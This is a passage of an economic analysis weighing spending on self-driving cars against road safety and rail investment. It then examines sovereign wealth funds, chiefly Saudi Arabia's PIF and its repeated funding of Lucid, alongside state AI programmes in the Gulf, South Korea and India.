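The benefit to society also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. Taking a robotaxi instead of driving home drunk avoids a large risk, but taking one instead of a bus adds a car to the road and improves safety little, if at all.

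### The cost of waiting

If investors spent $100 billion on self-driving cars in 2018 on average and could have earned 8% a year on other investments, the results must be worth about $252 billion by 2030 for them to do equally well:

**$100 billion × 1.08¹² ≈ $252 billion**

The amount rises quickly with the return they could have earned elsewhere and the time they have to wait.

| Return available elsewhere | Value needed in 2026 | In 2030 | In 2035 |
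|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $148 billion | $180 billion | $229 billion |
| 8% a year | $185 billion | $252 billion | $370 billion |
| 12% a year | $248 billion | $390 billion | $687 billion |

To be worth $252 billion in 2030 at a return of 8%, an industry with constant profits would have to earn about $20 billion a year indefinitely. At a profit of $2 per ride, that would take 10 billion rides a year, which is close to the 11 billion trips and deliveries Uber handled worldwide in 2024 and almost 400 times Waymo's current volume. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each giving as many rides as its cars do now, it would provide 2.5 million rides a week, a little over 1% of the total needed.

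But $100 billion may be the wrong starting point, because most of it went to companies that sell chips and parts for ordinary cars and have earned money from them for years. If companies spent the $34 billion of development money in 2020 on average, it would need to be worth only about $73 billion by 2030. Investors already value Waymo alone at more than that. But investors will also have to recover the billions that companies have spent since 2024, and a valuation can fall before anyone receives a profit.

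Waymo's success does not help the shareholders who paid for Cruise, Argo AI or Apple's car. An investor who owned a share of every company may do well in the end, while one who owned only GM lost money on robotaxis. Society lost less from the failures when engineers took what they had learned to other companies, as many did.

### What the money could have bought instead

Spending on American road safety is a good comparison, since one of the main benefits expected from robotaxis is fewer crashes. In *Safety Benefits of Highway Infrastructure Investments* (2017), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association, studied six kinds of road improvement, including roundabouts, median barriers, rumble strips and pedestrian crossings. It estimated that $146 billion of such work would bring $348 billion of benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 2.4.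 The work would prevent about 63,700 deaths and 350,000 serious injuries over 20 years.

At the same average ratio, $100 billion would bring $240 billion of benefits and prevent about 44,000 deaths. A government that chose the most dangerous roads first would do better than the average. But not every safety measure is worth its cost. *A systematic cost-benefit analysis of 29 road safety measures* (Daniels et al., 2019) found that benefits exceeded costs for 25 of the measures in its central estimate, but for only 14 under every assumption tested.

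The safety benefit of robotaxis can also be estimated in dollars. The US Department of Transportation values preventing an average injury crash at roughly $300,000, which includes pain and lost years of life as well as medical bills. At that value, the 841 fewer crashes in Waymo's figures were worth about $250 million, or 93 cents for each mile its cars drove. This estimate is probably too high, since many of the crashes caused only minor injuries, but even so it is only about an eighth of what Other Bets lost in a single quarter.

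At a safety benefit of 93 cents a mile, robotaxis would need to drive about 260 billion miles to match the $240 billion benefit from safer roads. Over 20 years, that is 13 billion miles a year, or about 0.4% of all American driving. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, this would take 260,000 cars, 13 times as many as Waymo wants by the end of 2027. Robotaxis could eventually match the road programme on safety alone, while also giving passengers convenient rides. But governments could have started building roundabouts in 2018 with little technical risk, and the road improvements would already be preventing deaths.

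Public transport has less certain returns. Before London opened its Elizabeth line, a new railway under the city, the official estimate was a benefit-cost ratio of about 2, or 3.1 with wider effects on the economy. At a ratio of 2, $100 billion of similar projects would bring $200 billion of benefits. The line cost almost £19 billion instead of the planned £14.8 billion and opened more than three years late, although it then attracted more passengers than expected. Many railways do worse. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average and carried about half the expected passengers. If benefits fall in line with passenger numbers, such errors would reduce a promised ratio of 2 to about 0.7:

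**(2 × 0.5) ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.7**

A well-chosen road-safety programme was thus the better bet in 2018 for anyone who cared mainly about preventing injuries, but few of the people funding self-driving cars were choosing between the two. In late November 2023, about eight weeks after the Cruise crash, GM announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its own shares, about as much as it spent on Cruise in total. The buyback suggests that GM would more likely have returned the money to shareholders than spent it on fixing dangerous junctions. The governments responsible for those junctions could have borrowed to fix them at any time in the decade, mostly at lower interest rates than today's.

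## Sovereign wealth funds in vehicles, mobility and AI

Governments set up sovereign wealth funds to save money, usually so that the country still has an income when its oil or gas runs out, or to build new industries at home.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is purely a savings fund. The government pays its oil and gas income into the fund, which invests all of it abroad. By 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion and owned around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. To preserve the capital, a guideline limits government withdrawals to the expected return after inflation, currently 3% a year. Investing abroad keeps oil money from bidding up Norwegian wages and prices, and it gives Norwegian companies no reason to lobby the fund.

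Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) says in its 2026–2030 strategy that financial returns are essential but not its only measure of performance, and that it measures success "over decades, not quarters" (PIF, 2026). Under the strategy, it will hold about 80% of its $925 billion portfolio in Saudi Arabia. The foreign share will be 20%, down from a peak of 30%, according to The National (2026).

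A sovereign wealth fund that must both earn returns and develop the domestic economy faces a conflict when the best investment for the fund is not the best one for the country. Suppose a fund can earn 6% a year on foreign shares or 3% on a car plant at home, and the plant would bring suppliers and workers further gains worth 4%. The plant's social return is 7%, so the country should build it. But a fund saving for later generations would buy the shares, because it could not use the gains of suppliers and workers to pay pensions. Having two goals also makes the fund's performance hard to judge. If the plant earns only 1%, the fund's managers can reply that the rest of the return went to suppliers and workers, and nobody can measure those gains well enough to prove them wrong.

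Investing at home also concentrates risk. When the oil price falls, the Saudi government loses revenue just as PIF's hotels, property projects and car showrooms lose customers.

PIF (2026) reported in August that its total shareholder return has been 5.8% a year since 2017. Norway's fund earned about 7.9% a year from 2017 to 2024, measured in its own basket of currencies. The periods and methods differ, so the gap of two percentage points is only rough. On $900 billion, it would be worth $18 billion a year. PIF's domestic projects would have to bring other Saudis that much each year to make up the difference. PIF says it contributed more than $342 billion to the non-oil economy between 2021 and 2025, but this figure does not subtract what the economy would have produced without PIF's spending. Some of the workers and suppliers would have produced something else, although many of the builders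 came from abroad for the work.

PIF's assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to over $900 billion. At a 5.8% annual return, $150 billion would have become about $264 billion in ten years. Most of the rest came from borrowing and from the state, which gave PIF assets including shares in the oil company Aramco, so the growth is not a sign of investment skill.

### PIF's money in Lucid

Lucid, which is based in California, makes luxury electric cars in Arizona. PIF agreed to invest in it in 2018, when it had no car on sale. Lucid listed its shares in 2021, and that November its market value was around $90 billion, which made PIF's stake of more than 60% worth over $50 billion on paper. PIF has kept the stake and added to it since. Lucid's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, gives the amounts PIF added from March 2024 to July 2026.

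| Date | New money or credit from PIF |
|---|---|
| 2018 | More than $1 billion for shares |
| December 2022 | $915 million for shares |
| June 2023 | $1.8 billion for shares |
| March 2024 | $1 billion for preferred shares |
| August 2024 | $750 million for preferred shares, and a $750 million credit line |
| October 2024 | $1.03 billion for ordinary shares |
| November 2025 | Credit line raised to $1.98 billion |
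| April 2026 | $550 million for preferred shares, and credit line raised to $2.48 billion |
| November 2026 | Credit line raised by $1.75 billion, to about $4.2 billion |

By late August Lucid had drawn $1.7 billion of the credit, according to Lucid (2026). PIF had therefore put about $5 billion into the company since March 2024. In July, 财联社's *沙特资本再下注新能源 Lucid获首富1.3亿美元投资* (2026) ("Saudi capital bets on new energy again as Lucid gets $130 million from the country's richest man") put PIF's total investment in Lucid at more than $9 billion. PIF also agreed, alongside two of Lucid's bond issues, to pay a bank about $1.07 billion for Lucid shares to be delivered later.

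PIF's ordinary shares in Lucid are now worth a small fraction of what it paid. Its ownership filing, *Schedule 13D* (2026), implies that it held about 177 million of them in April, or 45% of the total. Lucid's shares traded between $3.02 and $3.46 in late October and early November 2026, which made that holding worth $535–613 million. The shares PIF bought for $25.91 each in October 2024 had lost about 87% of their value.

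The preferred shares are harder to value. They rank ahead of ordinary shares if Lucid is wound up, and the latest ones add 9% a year to what Lucid owes their owner. PIF's claim on all its preferred shares was $3.07 billion in June. But if PIF had converted them into ordinary shares, those would have been worth less than $370 million at the November price. The preferred shares are worth close to the full claim only if Lucid recovers.

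In the third quarter of 2026, Lucid's revenue was $350 million, 4% more than a year earlier. The company made a gross loss of $258.3 million and used about $1.04 billion of cash, according to Arab News' *Lucid secures access to additional $1.75bn in PIF financing* (2026). It delivered 3,806 cars and built 2,954 (Dnistran, *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*, 2026). The gross loss was about $68,000 per car delivered, excluding spending on research, sales and head office.

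PIF's extra $1.75 billion of credit raised the money available to Lucid to $3.75 billion. Lucid expects this to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). If Lucid spent $1.04 billion a quarter, the money would run out in the summer of 2027, so the forecast depends on further savings.

### The Saudi factory and its main customer

Lucid opened a small plant on the Red Sea coast in 2023, where workers reassemble cars shipped from Arizona as kits. A full factory next to it should open in early 2027, with a planned capacity of about 155,000 cars a year. A Saudi state fund has offered loans of up to $1.4 billion for the project, and the investment ministry paid $97.5 million towards it in 2023.

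The ministry can suspend support if the plant does not reach the agreed scope within 55 months of the start of construction. Lucid started building in 2022, so that deadline will fall between late 2026 and the middle of 2027. If Lucid abandons the factory or barely uses it for a long time, the ministry can make Lucid hand it over at market value, minus part of the support already paid.

The government also promised in 2023 to buy at least 50,000 Lucid cars over ten years, with an option on another 50,000. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $96.2 million worth, which was 24% of Lucid's revenue and nearly all of its $98.2 million in sales in Saudi Arabia. At the end of June the government owed Lucid $186.6 million, more than it had spent on Lucid's cars in the previous six months, which suggests that it pays slowly.

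PIF has so far funded more industry in the United States than in Saudi Arabia. Only about 20% of Lucid's factories, equipment and other long-lived assets were in the kingdom in June. The full Saudi plant will raise that share, but a factory that relies on government orders will not face the export competition that tested Hyundai.

### Patience or a soft budget constraint

A patient investor and one that cannot bring itself to stop funding a venture may behave the same way for years. Both cover losses in the hope of later profits, as Alphabet did with Waymo. Only the funder's response to bad news reveals a soft budget constraint.

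The $9 billion PIF had already spent was irrelevant to its decision in November 2026. The extra credit made sense only if it increased what PIF and other Saudis could expect to get back by at least $1.75 billion. If they would be $10 billion better off with Lucid succeeding than failing, the credit would have to raise the chance of success by at least 17.5 percentage points.

Lucid's next chance is a midsize car priced below $50,000. Electrek reported in November 2025 that Lucid planned to start making it in late 2026 and had enough money to last through the first half of 2027. A year later, the launch had moved to the second half of 2027, and new credit from PIF had extended Lucid's funding to just after the launch. Lucid has a long record of missing targets, though this delay alone proves little because carmakers often miss launch dates. When it listed in 2021, Lucid forecast 135,000 deliveries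 in 2025. Lucid (2026) reports that it delivered 15,841 and sets a target of 25,000–27,000 cars for 2026. In the third quarter, it produced cars at a rate of fewer than 12,000 a year.

PIF and Lucid, which it controls, have also shown signs of discipline. Lucid appointed a new chief executive in June 2026, cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory and dismissed staff. By November it had found $800 million of the $1.4 billion in savings it planned for the year. PIF has switched from ordinary shares to loans and preferred shares, which give it priority over other shareholders but do not protect it from Lucid's losses.

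Private investment on similar terms would be good evidence of patience, because private investors have no reason to support Saudi industry. The evidence here is mixed. Uber has invested $500 million and agreed to buy at least 35,000 Lucid cars for robotaxis, according to Arab News' *PIF commits $550m to Lucid as Uber expands robotaxi partnership* (2026). But PIF is also an investor in Uber, and Lucid's chairman sits on Uber's board. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi billionaire, bought about 5% of Lucid for $129.5 million in July 2026, after the company denied rumours of bankruptcy (The National's *Saudi Prince Alwaleed buys $129.5m stake in Lucid as EV maker* (2026)). He is not fully independent either, because PIF bought part of his investment company in 2022. By the end of October his new shares had lost more than half their value.

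PIF's credit line to Lucid is now about three times the company's stock market value. Few private lenders would accept that, and PIF has not published any target that Lucid must meet to keep its support. The evidence so far fits a soft budget constraint better than patience. That judgement could change in 2027 if Lucid sells the midsize car to private buyers for more than it costs to make, or if Lucid misses its dates again and PIF and the investment ministry hold back money. Financial pressure alone will not force PIF to stop, because $9 billion is only about 1% of its assets.

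### Ceer, Uber, the Vision Fund and Volkswagen

PIF also founded a Saudi car brand, Ceer, in 2022 with Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. Ceer licenses technology from BMW and buys its drive systems from a Hyundai subsidiary. It planned to sell its first cars in 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. PIF owns 70% of a joint venture with Hyundai that is building a plant to make 50,000 cars a year.

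Saudis buy around 800,000 cars a year, nearly all of them with petrol engines. Athukorala estimates that a plant needs to make about 200,000 cars a year to be efficient. If that is right, Lucid, Ceer and the Hyundai venture are unlikely to all reach that volume without large exports. Australia had the same problem with three carmakers in a small market. The Saudi plants are close together, though, so they could share suppliers.

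PIF has done better as a minority shareholder in companies that don't depend on it. In 2016 it paid $3.5 billion for Uber shares and got a seat on the board. At $80 a share, a price that Uber exceeded for much of 2025, the shares were worth about $5.8 billion, a gain of roughly two-thirds. However, the same money would have more than tripled by then in a fund that tracked the S&P 500, including dividends.

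In 2017 PIF promised $45 billion to SoftBank's Vision Fund, almost half of the total. If the fund had divided its $1.2 billion profit on Cruise in proportion to what investors put in, PIF's share would have been about $550 million, though the actual rules were more complicated. The fund lost heavily on other companies, including the Chinese ride-hailing firm Didi and the office company WeWork. The fund also put $940 million into Nuro, which supplies the self-driving technology for Uber's Lucid robotaxis, so PIF's money has gone into Uber, Lucid and Nuro.

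PIF's most expensive decision about cars may have been selling its Tesla shares. It bought almost 5% of the company in 2018 and sold nearly all of that stake in late 2019, shortly before the price soared. The shares would have been worth roughly $50 billion at the end of 2025. Nobody could have known that in 2019, but the sale shows that the opportunity cost of investing in Lucid includes stakes in other carmakers as well as roads and schools.

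Qatar's sovereign fund has treated its investments in carmakers purely as savings. It bought into Volkswagen in 2009, when the sports-car maker Porsche needed cash after failing to take over Volkswagen. Qatar holds about 10% of Volkswagen's shares, 17% of the votes and seats on the supervisory board. It received about €1 billion from a special dividend in January 2023, after Volkswagen listed Porsche's car business on the stock market. But Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third within days in 2015, when the company admitted cheating on emissions tests, and the Porsche shares Qatar bought at €82.50 in 2022 were trading below €50 by late 2025. Even so, Qatar never had to rescue Volkswagen and could have sold its shares at any time.

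### State money in AI

PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, develop Arabic-language AI models and invest in AI companies. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, the first target alone would cost about $78 billion. PIF invested just over $199 billion at home in the five years to 2025, or about $40 billion a year, so the first target would use up almost two years' worth of its domestic investment unless partners paid for most of it. Several partners, including the chip designer AMD and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, have agreed to take part. Humain has invested $3 billion in xAI in return.

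Humain's growth also depends on the United States, which controls exports of advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let Humain buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided it met security and reporting rules. In racks like those on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, that many chips would draw about 70 megawatts, less than 4% of the 2030 target. It is too early to say whether Humain will earn a return. Cheap Saudi electricity is a limited advantage, because chips cost far more than power.

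Abu Dhabi's MGX is closer to a savings fund. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, created it in 2024 with G42, a local AI company. MGX bought shares in OpenAI in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. A year later OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, so the stake had roughly tripled on paper, before allowing for new shares issued to others. MGX has also invested in xAI and in American data centres. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 shows that such gains can shrink before an investor sells.

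G42 is building a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, mainly for OpenAI. In return for access to chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. Each gigawatt built at home therefore commits the country to financing another in the United States. That investment should still earn a return, but it does not help build an industry in Abu Dhabi.

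Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a large investor in AI, because Nvidia and Microsoft are among its biggest holdings. Its managers estimated in 2025 that a collapse in AI shares could reduce the fund's value by about a third. This exposure grew because the fund owns shares in nearly every large company, not because Norway chose AI as a national project.

South Korea has attached stricter conditions to its programme than Saudi Arabia has to Lucid. In 2025 the government chose five teams to develop Korean AI models and set aside about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) in chips, data and other support. It planned to review the teams every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. At the first review, in January 2026, it dropped two teams, including that of Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used part of a Chinese model. The government then let a new team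 join, which made the competition a little less strict than planned. Even so, it had dropped a prominent firm, a kind of decision that Malaysia avoided with Proton for thirty years.

The programme is small compared with South Korea's National Growth Fund, which is to provide 150 trillion won (over $100 billion) in loans and investments over five years, about a fifth of it for AI. The fund's success will depend on whether officials can be as strict with large loans as they were with the model developers.

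India's programme mainly provides computing power. In March 2024 the government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and by late 2025 it had arranged access to more than 38,000 chips. Universities and start-ups rent them, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost. One of the start-ups, Sarvam, released models for Indian languages in February 2026. India is not trying to match Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which together spend more on capital projects in a day than the programme's five-year budget. A programme this small can displace little else, and it will be worthwhile if Indians get services that foreign models would not have provided as well or as cheaply.

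### Which projects the funds have cut

PIF expanded into AI while it was delaying some of its largest construction projects. The best known is The Line, a 170 km long city planned for about 9 million people as part of Neom, a $500 billion development in the north-west. In April 2026 PIF's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said that PIF had cancelled nothing at Neom, but that finishing The Line by 2030 was "not a must", The National reported. Reuters had reported in January that work had stopped on the Mukaab, a giant cube-shaped building in Riyadh. The same month, organisers postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, which were due to be held at a Neom ski resort. PIF had already reduced the value of its giant projects by about $8 billion in its 2024 accounts.

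Al Rumayyan mentioned AI as one reason for PIF to keep reassessing its investments, but he did not say that money for The Line had gone to Humain, and there are simpler explanations for the delays. The Line would have been hard to afford even without investment in AI, because the Saudi government ran a deficit of about 245 billion riyals ($65 billion) in 2025 and forecast another of $44 billion for 2026.

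AI may still have influenced which parts of Neom survived. Al Rumayyan said that the country "must have" Oxagon, Neom's industrial port, where the Saudi company DataVolt plans a $5 billion data centre. The port also has uses unrelated to AI, so this is weak evidence that AI displaced The Line.

Lucid has fared better than The Line. Seven months after Al Rumayyan defended the delays at Neom, PIF gave Lucid its largest increase in credit so far. A working car company may well deserve money more than an unfinished city, but PIF does not publish the return it requires from each project, so outsiders cannot check whether it held both to the same standard.
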